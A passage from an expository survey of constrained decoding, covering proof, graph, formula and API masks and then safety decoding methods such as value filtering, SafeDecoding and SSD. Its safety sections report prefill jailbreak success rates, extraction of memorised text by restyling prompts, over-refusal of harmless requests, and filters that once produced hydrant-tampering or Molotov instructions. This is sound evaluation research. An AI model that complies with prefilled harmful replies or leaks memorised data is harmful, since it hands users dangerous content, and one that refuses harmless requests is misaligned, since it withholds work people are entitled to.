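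Suppose the starting clauses are (1), (−1 + 2) and (−2). The checker tries every pair:

- (1) and (−1 + 2) give (2).
- (−1 + 2) and (−2) give (−1).
- (1) and (−2) have no number in common, so they give nothing.

The mask therefore forces an opening bracket and then allows only "2" or a minus sign. If the model writes "2", it must close the bracket. The checker adds (2) to the list and searches again. Now (2) and (−2) give the empty clause, so the model can finish the proof. The model can also write (−1) first, but this adds only one step because the checker rejects repeated clauses.

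Ma and Hu tested models on the pigeonhole problem, which asks for a proof that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Each model made 50 attempts per condition. With the mask, every attempt succeeded for both one hole and two. Without it, many models sometimes succeeded with one hole, but none produced a correct proof with two. In an informal test, ChatGPT-5 solved the two-hole problem without a mask, so the task does not require one.

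An increase from 0% to 100% is the largest gain from any mask discussed so far, but the checker may account for most of it. The experiment did not include a program that picks legal steps at random. With one hole, such a program could not fail, because every sequence of legal steps reaches the contradiction within three steps. With two holes, there are six numbered statements and at most 729 possible clauses, since each statement can appear plain, negated or not at all. The checker forbids repeats, so a proof that keeps going must eventually reach the contradiction. The 1,000-token limit rules out a very long search, and the models may have helped guide it, but the results do not show how much. The prompts also differed slightly, as only the unmasked one had comments in its worked example.

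With three holes, the list of legal clauses grew too long for the checker. Ma and Hu then added a rule that ended a clause as soon as it was legal, because extra terms only weaken it. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B could complete the proof in 126 to 627 clauses. Because the rule excludes longer clauses that are also legal, it supplies part of a strategy.

Earlier researchers, including Poesia and colleagues in 2023, also tried to guide models to valid deductions. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes their method as iterative constrained decoding through a model's public interface, and notes that such methods can require so many calls that they become expensive.

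### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, for example from a person to a place of birth. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, make a model reason along these links:

1. Software finds the people, places and other things that the question mentions, and follows the graph's links outward from them for up to two steps.
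2. It writes each resulting path as a line of text and splits the line into tokens.
3. It stores the lines in a prefix tree, a structure that merges lines with the same beginning.
4. While the model writes a path, the decoder allows only tokens that continue a stored line. The mask then switches off, and the model proposes an answer.

The decoder keeps the ten most likely paths with their answers, and a second, general-purpose model reads them and gives the final answer.

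Without the mask, the first model sometimes generates links that are not in the graph. When asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, it generated a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". On Complex WebQuestions, whose questions combine several facts, only 48.1% of the correct answers without the mask came with a path that exists in the graph. With the mask, all of them did, and the share of questions answered correctly was almost the same. On WebQuestionsSP, which has simpler questions, the mask improved accuracy.

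On the harder questions, more than half of the correct unmasked outputs contained a step that the mask prohibits. If all of these had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen by more than half. It hardly fell, so the model must have reached most of those answers by permitted paths or gained other correct answers to replace them. A rule can therefore exclude a large share of a model's correct outputs with almost no loss of accuracy if the model has other routes to the answer.

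The model also has to choose a relevant path. Luo and colleagues trained their models on the shortest paths between questions and answers, and compared them with untrained models under the same mask. In each case below, ChatGPT gave the final answer on WebQuestionsSP:

| Model that wrote the paths | Trained on paths? | Questions with a correct answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 28.3 |
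| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 38.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 92.7 |

ChatGPT scored 59.3% without any paths, so the paths from the untrained models seem to have lowered its score, even though every link in them was in the graph. The prompts differed, and ChatGPT may have relied on the paths instead of its own knowledge. Still, a trained model beat an untrained one 140 times its size, which suggests that most of the method's accuracy comes from the choice among legal paths.

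### Formulas for a solver

Masks can also help a model translate a problem into formal notation, which separate software then solves. Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, tested this with 13 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The mask allowed only well-formed formulas. The tests were 204 logic problems from FOLIO and 1,000 word problems from GSM-Symbolic. For each, they reported how many outputs the solver could run and how many led to the right answer. Averaged over the 13 models, the results in per cent are:

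| Test | Worked examples in prompt | Runs, no mask | Runs, mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 0 | 19 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| FOLIO | 5 | 42 | 71 | 24 | 32 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0 | 13 | 98 | 6 | 16 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 5 | 74 | 99 | 27 | 27 |

Without examples, few models used the solver's notation correctly, and the mask made many more outputs usable. In the last row, by contrast, the average number of correct answers stayed the same even though the mask fixed nearly all the outputs that would not run. On the logic problems with five examples, about 57% of the unmasked outputs that ran were correct, compared with 45% of the masked ones, so the outputs that the mask fixed were probably less accurate than the rest.

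The average in the last row also combines gains for some weaker models with losses for stronger ones. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 17% to 31%, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 56% to 36%, even though more of its outputs ran (99%, up from 96%). The mask must have changed many outputs that would have run and been correct without it.

Raspanti and colleagues suggest that distorted probabilities hurt larger models because those models have already learned the notation. Their grammar could also be the cause, since it has no direct way to write a negative number and allows at most six terms in a row without brackets. They also adapted the grammar to llama.cpp, whose grammar mask had lowered accuracy on school mathematics in tests by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Checking how many of the correct unmasked outputs break the grammar would help separate these explanations.

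Even with the mask, more than a quarter of the FOLIO outputs failed to run. In some, the model used the same predicate with one argument in one formula and two arguments in another. Each formula is well formed by itself, so an ordinary grammar cannot detect the conflict.

### Typed code and web requests

A checker can catch that kind of error only if it keeps track of what the model has already defined. Mündler and colleagues built such a checker in 2025 for TypeScript, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. Nagy and colleagues describe that work and also enforce types in their own system, ChopChop. As with their sums of odd integers, the checker has to consider what could still follow. "1 + myString" wrongly adds a number to a piece of text, but the checker can't reject it yet because the model could continue it to "1 + myString.length", which adds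 two numbers.

ChopChop represents all the programs that the unfinished code could still become, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any remain. It produced valid programs more often than decoding with a grammar mask or no mask. But a program with correct types can still do the wrong thing, so a higher rate of valid programs does not necessarily mean more working code.

Maninger and colleagues measured both the validity and the correctness of requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Their software converts each service's published specification of accepted requests into a mask that narrows the model's choices in stages. Once the model has chosen a type of request, the mask allows only addresses that accept that type. The address determines which arguments are allowed, and each argument determines what type of value can follow. The mask also prevents the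 model from closing the argument list before writing every required argument.

The researchers tested open-weight models on 395 tasks with greedy decoding. In one version the model wrote the whole request, and in the other it received the address and wrote only the arguments. The average results in per cent were:

| Measure | Whole request, no mask | Whole request, mask | Arguments only, no mask | Arguments only, mask |
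|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address or argument not in the specification | 31 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Code that runs | 92 | 81 | 98 | 85 |
| Correct request | 13 | 28 | 26 | 57 |

Correct requests more than doubled, even though less of the code ran. The averages exclude models that produced no working code. Several models produced working code only with the mask, so the columns for whole requests do not cover exactly the same models.

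To help separate the effect of enforcing the specification from that of supplying its facts, the researchers also tested the models without a mask, adding the documentation for five likely addresses to the prompt. Invented addresses and arguments became much rarer, but the share of requests that were entirely correct rose only to 22%, and the score for arguments alone barely changed. Many models added optional arguments from the documentation that the task did not need. The mask supplied similar information and did considerably better, so enforcement seems to have helped beyond supplying the information, at least in this test.

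The benefit was less consistent on 28 tasks taken from real software projects. Average correctness rose again, but with the mask, 6 of 23 models did worse on whole requests and 3 did worse on arguments. With so few tasks, each one is worth almost 4 points. The mask also excluded a valid way of writing the request that some models may prefer. Generation ran at about 7 to 10 tokens per second instead of 30, though the researchers had not optimised their software for speed.

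### Correcting a step and continuing

Masking requires deciding whether a step is valid before the model has finished writing it. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) instead lets the model write part of its reasoning and then corrects any passage that breaks a written protocol. The software can replace a phrase, go back and try other continuations until one is acceptable, or insert a required statement. The model then continues from the corrected text as if it had written it itself.

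The experiment tested this on sudden hearing loss. Damage to the inner ear or its nerve (sensorineural loss) calls for prompt treatment with steroids, but a problem that stops sound from reaching the inner ear (conductive loss) does not. Doctors can tell the two apart with a tuning fork. Under one rule, if a patient with a bad left ear hears the fork better on the right and the model concludes that the loss is conductive, the software rejects that conclusion and tries again.

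An 8-billion-parameter medical model answered 1,000 artificial cases of each kind. An answer counted as correct if it recommended steroids for sensorineural loss or did not recommend them for conductive loss. The share of correct answers in per cent was:

| Method | Sensorineural loss | Conductive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5 | 1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1 | 58.9 |
| Choosing among complete answers | 39.5 | not reported |
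| Rejecting bad steps and retrying | 40.3 | not reported |
| Fixed replacements and insertions | 33.7 | not reported |
| All corrections together | 83.5 | 77.9 |

Asking the model to reason mostly shifted errors from one type of hearing loss to the other, while the full set of corrections improved results for both. Compared with reasoning alone, the corrections fixed 610 sensorineural cases and made 26 correct answers wrong, so about 90% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. For conductive loss, they fixed 200 cases and made 10 correct answers wrong, and 98% stayed correct. The corrections took 2.8 times as long as ordinary reasoning on the sensorineural cases and 1.3 times as long on the conductive ones.

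Much of this gain may come from the medical knowledge of the people who wrote the rules. The tuning-fork results are enough to diagnose every test case, and the rules describe how to interpret them. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia point out that no rule inserts the recommendation for steroids, although one inserts a statement that sensorineural loss needs urgent treatment. Putting the same rules in the prompt would show how much of the gain comes from the information alone.

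The sensorineural cases needed 17 corrections on average, partly because the model kept returning to its first diagnosis. In one example, the software rejected an early diagnosis three times, and the model generated nearly the same sentence each time before it produced an opening without a diagnosis. In some of the spoiled cases, repeated corrections led the model to misread the test results or drop the steroid recommendation.

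### Valid steps that exclude the best answer

Li (2026), in *Constrained Path Reasoning*, measures a different loss of capability, which comes from committing to an intermediate stage. GPT-5.5 made three attempts at each of 30 optimisation problems, which ask for the best solution that satisfies a set of limits. An answer was usable if it satisfied the limits and came close to the best known solution. The model gave usable answers 41.1% of the time when it answered directly, and 90.0% when it wrote the problem as a formal program for a solver. When it also had to choose a way to simplify the problem before the solver ran, the figure dropped to 20.0%.

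The experiment masked no tokens, so the 70-point loss does not measure the capability lost to masking, but it shows how restricting answers to valid ones can fail. In 38 of the 90 attempts, the simplified problem allowed only solutions that satisfied the original limits. All 38 answers were valid, but none was close enough to the best solution to be usable, because the simplification had also excluded the good solutions.

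A mask based on incomplete rules can also block correct answers. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the search stops after two links, so the model cannot write a path to an answer three links away, or one that relies on a fact missing from the graph. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) reports a similar problem in translating sentences into formal notation. A grammar mask raised trained models' scores by an average of 2.7% when training data was scarce, but when data was plentiful the gain was less than 1%, and in some settings the mask lowered accuracy. The researchers had built the grammars from the training examples, so the grammars lacked some combinations that the test required.

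A better model makes fewer errors for the mask to prevent, while the gaps in the rule stay the same. This could be another reason the mask hurt Qwen2.5-14B but helped smaller models. A developer who moves to a stronger model therefore needs to retest the mask, even if it clearly helped the previous one.

All these methods also depend on an explicit standard for a valid step, such as the rules of chess or a service's specification, and most reasoning in ordinary prose has none. A program cannot list every legitimate next step in an argument about history or business strategy, and half a sentence is often not enough to determine which claim the model is about to make. Even the proof checker checked only the clauses, not the reasoning in the ordinary-language comments that the models could write between them.

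## Experiments that prohibit unsafe or copied text during generation

A JSON checker can work out exactly which prefixes could still become valid, but no program can tell which unfinished answers will end in harm. A reply that starts by listing household chemicals may turn into advice on storing them or a recipe for poison. Most safety methods therefore use a score from a model trained on examples of safe and unsafe text. These methods let some harmful text through and also raise false alarms that disrupt legitimate answers. Because most requests are legitimate, even a low false-alarm rate can affect many useful answers.

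Besides masking tokens, most of these methods reweight the tokens that remain, or let the model write a passage and then replace it.

### Filtering tokens by their expected safety

The closest thing to an ordinary mask is the method of Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Their score, the value, is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unmodified model carries on from the current text:

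$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = P(\text{the response is safe} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

This value is the survival probability from exact conditioning, with "safe" in place of "allowed". The decoder keeps a token only if adding it leaves the value at or above a threshold c. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

Suppose the threshold c is 0.3 and three possible tokens have values of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.10. The filter removes the token with a value of 0.10 and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. It does not change a response whose value never drops below c. An ordinary mask would keep all three tokens, because each could still lead to a safe ending. Controlled decoding, an older method, multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its value, which changes the odds even when every option is fairly safe.

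In one example, the prompt was a question about how to open all the fire hydrants in town. Both responses warned that it is illegal to tamper with hydrants without approval, and they first differed in the word after "without". The unmodified model wrote "permission" and then gave a step-by-step guide, while the filtered model wrote "authorization" and advised against trying.

If the values are exact, the filter can never lower the expected safety of the output. Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. If p is the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely, then for that prompt

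$$P(\text{the filter intervenes} \mid \text{the response would have been safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a whole set of prompts, the second fraction becomes its average over the safe responses. The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, which change as the model writes. Among responses that turn out safe, these odds rise and fall, but their average stays at its starting level. A quantity that is never negative and keeps a constant average can rarely grow to many times its starting value. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1/9. To trigger a threshold of 0.3, they must reach 7/3, which is 21 times their starting value, and this can happen in at most 1 in 21 safe responses, or 4.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 raises the limit to 11.1%.

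But the true value is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it from the language model's internal activations with a small neural network. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each, using safety labels from another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because an estimate can break the mathematical guarantee, they set the threshold by experiment. They take about 1,000 new responses, keep the safe ones, and record each one's lowest score. They choose the highest threshold that would have disturbed no more than a target share of these safe responses, which they call α.

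This procedure controls the average false-alarm rate no matter how poor the score is, as long as later prompts resemble the calibration prompts. But a poor score makes the filter less protective, because the threshold has to be lower to avoid interfering with safe text.

### What the filter changed

To save time, the software scores only the tokens it samples, not the whole vocabulary. It draws one token from the model and accepts it if its score meets the threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest score, so a token below the threshold can still appear. This fallback was rare at most settings, but its rate was about 70% on one dataset at the strictest setting.

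The main tests used prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two datasets with many requests that invite harmful answers. The unmodified model gave harmless answers to 84% of the HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of the BeaverTails ones. With the filter, the results in per cent were:

| Target false-alarm rate (α) | HH-RLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged |
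|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 85.2 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 69.2 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 92.5 | 51.0 | 31.0 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 95.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 |

At the mildest setting, the filter changed about one response in six but did not measurably improve safety. If it changed 5% of the safe responses, a rough calculation suggests that most of its changes were to unsafe ones. It would have changed about three quarters of those, mostly to other unsafe responses. Safety clearly improved only at a target of 45%, where the filter changed more than half of all responses.

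The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret as a loss of capability. The judging model was told to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with a crime, and as unhelpful if it refused such a request or answered with advice on prevention. Some of the 8-point fall on HH-RLHF is therefore the intended effect of the filter. The helpfulness scores also have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

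The filter's responses stayed much closer to the unmodified model's than those of three other steering methods that used the same score, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts. The other methods changed every response, and they made responses that were already safe less safe and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant loss of either. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better on these two datasets, but it had no advantage on a third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

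An intervention can also make a safe response unsafe. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filter altered that response, and the new version began to describe how to make a Molotov cocktail. The safety results also depend on the judge, since the same Llama model labelled the training data and scored the final outputs. It agreed with human labels in 256 of 280 cases.

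Einbinder and colleagues showed that a filter can leave most safe responses unchanged. They did not test mathematics, coding or any other task with a correct answer, so their experiments do not show how much accuracy a model loses when the filter intervenes.

### How false alarms become lost accuracy

That cost can be estimated from the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model answers 80% of harmless maths questions correctly and a filter interrupts 5% of its responses, right and wrong ones alike. Then 4% of all responses are both correct and interrupted, so under sampling the filter can cost at most 4 points. The actual loss depends on how often an interrupted response still reaches the right answer:

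| Interrupted responses that end up correct, % | Overall accuracy, % | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 78 | 2 |
| 0 | 76 | 4 |

Experiments have to measure how often a filter wrongly blocks text per response, because token-level errors that can seem harmless in short chats add up in longer outputs. If a filter wrongly blocked one token in 1,000, independently each time, it would interrupt 39% of 500-token answers and over 99% of 5,000-token reasoning traces.

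A filter with a low average false-alarm rate can also interrupt many answers in one subject. Suppose 1% of requests are about chemistry, and the filter interrupts half of the responses to those but only 1% of all other responses. Its overall false-alarm rate is only about 1.5%. Calibration on general chat would not detect the high rate in chemistry, and it could overstate the rate for school mathematics, which contains little that resembles harmful text.

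### Blending in a more cautious model

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a second model instead of a separate safety score. This expert is a copy of the original model with extra training in refusing harmful requests. At each step, the decoder finds likely tokens that both models share and excludes the rest. It then reweights the shared tokens:

$$P(y) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y) + w \, \big(P_{\text{expert}}(y) - P_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

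Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "I", as in "I cannot", a probability of 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With w = 0.75, "Sure" falls to 0.25 and "I" rises to 0.55, so the response will probably start as a refusal. SafeDecoding is therefore partly a mask and partly a reweighting. It has no explicit threshold for harm, and the two models' probabilities can also differ for a harmless answer.

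In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that the safety method substantially reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contain nothing dangerous. Accuracy fell from 21.5% to 10.5% for Vicuna-7B, from 81.5% to 68.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 93.2% to 82.3% for Qwen3-8B.

Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, NGSD, which uses a small expert model and intervenes only when its predictions and the main model's repeatedly differ. The three models tested scored 17.8%, 78.8% and 93.3% with NGSD. Their SafeDecoding figures may also overstate how much the original method reduces capability. They describe it as correcting every token, whereas Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe the original as correcting only the first few. If the correction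 ran through the whole solution, it could have disrupted the working at many more points.

Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model. The researchers scored GSM8K solutions by how many words they shared with the reference solution, which is a poor substitute for checking the answer. SafeDecoding lowered this score from 24.6 to 15.5 for Vicuna, but only from 15.9 to 14.6 for Llama-2-7B and from 32.3 to 31.5 for Llama-2-13B.

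False alarms also cause models to refuse requests they should answer. FalseReject tests for this with harmless requests that look malicious, and higher scores are better. In tests by Shen and colleagues, SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score from 79.2% to 49.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 60.0% to 49.9%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 22.0% to 29.7%.

SafeDecoding reduced capability but protected against only some attacks. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 96% to zero. When the attacker supplied the first 10 tokens of a harmful reply, the success rate barely changed, falling from 67% to 66%. On Qwen3-8B, SafeDecoding raised the success rate of this second attack from 3% to 12%.

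### Switching between two sets of tokens

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) tries to avoid these losses by checking how often the two models agree. Its expert is TinyLlama, a small 1.1-billion-parameter model trained further to break off harmful replies that have already started. The small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

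The share of drafted tokens that survive this check is the match ratio. On a harmless request, both models usually try to help and the ratio is high. On a harmful one, the large model may comply while the small one refuses, so the ratio drops. SSD uses it to switch between two modes:

- **High agreement:** the decoder chooses from likely tokens that both models share and gives the expert little weight. If the large model's top choices are missing from the shared set, it uses the large model's own list.
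- **Low agreement:** the decoder chooses from the likely tokens of either model and gives the expert more weight, so a refusal remains possible even if the large model considers it unlikely.

In both modes, SSD excludes tokens outside the chosen set and reweights those inside it. Wang and colleagues compared it on Llama-2-7B with SafeDecoding and with safety training, for which they fine-tuned the large model itself to stop harmful replies:

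| Measure | Unmodified | SafeDecoding | SSD | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 3.87 | 4.08 | 4.00 |
| GSM8K word overlap | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, % | 20.0 | 28.4 | 20.8 | 29.6 |
| Success of an attack that supplies 20 tokens, % | 34.2 | 34.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

SSD provided nearly as much protection as safety training and caused far fewer false refusals. Llama-2-13B's helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.36, while Vicuna's fell from 4.12 to 3.98. SSD also took 8% to 29% less time per token than the unmodified models.

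Mathematics scores fell more than general helpfulness scores. Llama-2-13B's overlap score dropped from 32.3 to 26.5, probably because TinyLlama, which is very weak at mathematics, still influences word choice when the models agree. When Shen and colleagues tested SSD, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.5% to 69.1%, almost as much as SafeDecoding did. Qwen3-8B's score did not fall. High scores on a general helpfulness test therefore don't rule out a large loss on reasoning.

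### Banned expressions and rewritten claims

A list of forbidden words needs no learned score, but it covers only a small part of what makes text harmful. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, banned a public list of slurs and other profanity from the output of Llama-3-8B. They compared a plain mask with a method that approximates exact conditioning. This method takes an ordinary output, considers similar outputs with no banned expressions, and resamples among them according to their probability under the model.

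The experiments used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and an automatic service rated the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations was rated toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, and lower figures indicate more natural writing.

| Method | Toxic prompts, % | Non-toxic prompts, % | Perplexity |
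|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 38.30 | 7.60 | 14.45 |
| Plain mask | 32.43 | 6.93 | 14.50 |
| Resampling | 28.00 | 6.35 | 14.50 |

The mask removed every listed expression, but toxic continuations became only about 6 points less common after toxic prompts. A model can insult someone without swearing, just as it can keep checking its work without writing "wait". Resampling with the same list reduced toxicity more, probably because it also avoids hostile sentences that would have led to a banned word.

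Neither method made the text noticeably less natural. But Ahmed and colleagues did not measure whether it remained useful. Perplexity would not show the loss to a user who needs a slur explained or a threatening message quoted in full.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks whole claims instead of individual words. A claim is a stretch of text that ends at, for example, a full stop or a new line. After each claim, a separate guardrail model rates the text's risk. If the risk is too high, the decoder deletes the claim and tries again. After too many failures, it perturbs the model's stored record of the text to encourage a different continuation.

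Checking finished claims avoids having to judge a sentence from its first few words. Kang and colleagues also claim that, without the last-resort step, the method samples exactly from the model's own distribution over safe outputs. They assume that one unsafe claim makes the whole output unsafe and that a safe output exists.

That result doesn't hold in general, because the decoder goes back only one claim. In the earlier example of openings A and B, suppose the opening is one claim and the ending is the next. After A, the decoder would reject about 99 endings out of 100 but would never replace A, so 90% of outputs would still open with A, compared with 8% under exact conditioning. Rewriting claim by claim therefore distorts the distribution in the same way as masking token by token. The proof fails because it omits the extra chances each retry gives to the claims that pass.

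On two sets of harmful requests, C-SafeGen had a lower measured risk than the other methods tested, including SafeDecoding. It took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with stored computations, while generating ten responses and choosing the safest took over 40. The guardrail's rating was also the measure of risk, which favors C-SafeGen because it keeps rewriting until the guardrail approves. Kang and colleagues did not measure helpfulness or accuracy on harmless tasks. They acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the quality of the guardrail and may fail if real requests differ from the test data.

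### Insecure code and copied text

Rules for prohibiting insecure code and copied text are clearer. Programmers know many of the function calls and missing checks that make software insecure, and a computer can test whether a passage matches a stored text. Lessons from early research on both still apply.

In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), Fu and colleagues made models include phrases associated with secure code and avoid phrases associated with vulnerable code. They counted a program as a success only if it was secure and worked. By that standard, constrained decoding did better than prefix tuning, a light form of training that had made programs more secure but less likely to work. Measuring security alone would have missed the drop in working programs.

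The improvement comes from both masking and the programmer's knowledge of security contained in the phrases. Such rules are also imperfect, because a dangerous function can be safe in context, and a program can contain every recommended phrase and still have a flaw. As with the code checkers in later experiments, the loss in capability depends largely on how many working programs the rule rejects.

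The rule for blocking copied text can be even more exact. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a decoder that blocks any token that would complete a sequence of a fixed length from the training data. It checks each sequence against a Bloom filter, a compact record that always matches stored sequences but occasionally matches one that was never stored. The decoder therefore prevents all exact copying of that length, but occasionally blocks text that isn't copied.

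The models still revealed memorised text with small changes in wording, spacing or capital letters. A user could encourage this by changing the style of the prompt, such as by writing it in capitals. The mask worked as designed, but the rule covered only verbatim copying. More recent research, such as the 2026 work on estimating near-verbatim extraction, therefore also covers copies with small differences.

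Extending the rule to near copies would bring back false alarms. Even the exact rule can block legal clauses, common programming idioms and famous quotations, which appear in training data and which legitimate answers often need word for word. Requiring a longer match before blocking spares more ordinary phrases but lets longer copied passages through.

### Safety training and output filtering

Refusing to use a decoding constraint doesn't avoid a capability tax, because other safety methods have costs as well. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the cost of training. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version, called DirectRefusal, each response had a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning. The results in per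 cent were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

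Part of the larger loss may come from the short reasoning in the training examples, because a model that learns to think briefly about harmful questions may also think briefly about mathematics. Training on equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate this effect from the effect of learning to refuse, but Huang and colleagues did not do this. The loss also depends on the model. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by only 1 point, perhaps because a related model had written the training examples. It also reduced harmful answers less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

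Output filtering can lower accuracy on a harmless task only by rejecting correct answers. In Self-Exam, a simple output filter, the model reads its finished response and judges whether it is harmful. Shen and colleagues found that this lowered GSM8K accuracy from 21.5% to 17.3% for Vicuna and from 81.5% to 77.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-8B's rose slightly, from 93.2% to 93.9%. If Vicuna's answers were the same with and without the filter, it judged about a fifth of its correct solutions harmful, which shows that a weak model can misjudge even obviously harmless text.

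None of these studies compares decoding constraints, safety training and output filtering on the same model and the same capability tests. Wang and colleagues included safety training but used Self-Exam only in their attack tests. Shen and colleagues tested Self-Exam on mathematics but did not include safety training. Both teams tested Vicuna-7B and scored GSM8K by word overlap, which allows a rough comparison:

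| Method | GSM8K overlap, Wang and colleagues | GSM8K overlap, Shen and colleagues | Attack success, Wang and colleagues, % | Attack success, Shen and colleagues, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.6 | 27.1 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| SafeDecoding | 15.5 | 15.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| SSD | 22.4 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 32.1 |
| Safety training | 11.0 | not tested | 26.7 | not tested |
| Self-Exam | not tested | 24.4 | not tested | 27.3 |

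The attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply. On Vicuna, safety training reduced the overlap score most, and SSD and Self-Exam reduced it least. That ranking may not hold for newer models, since Vicuna dates from 2023 and solves only about a fifth of these problems. The same method also gave quite different results in the two sets of tests. A fairer comparison would adjust each method until all of them let through the same share of harmful answers, because a method that blocks very little can easily preserve capability.
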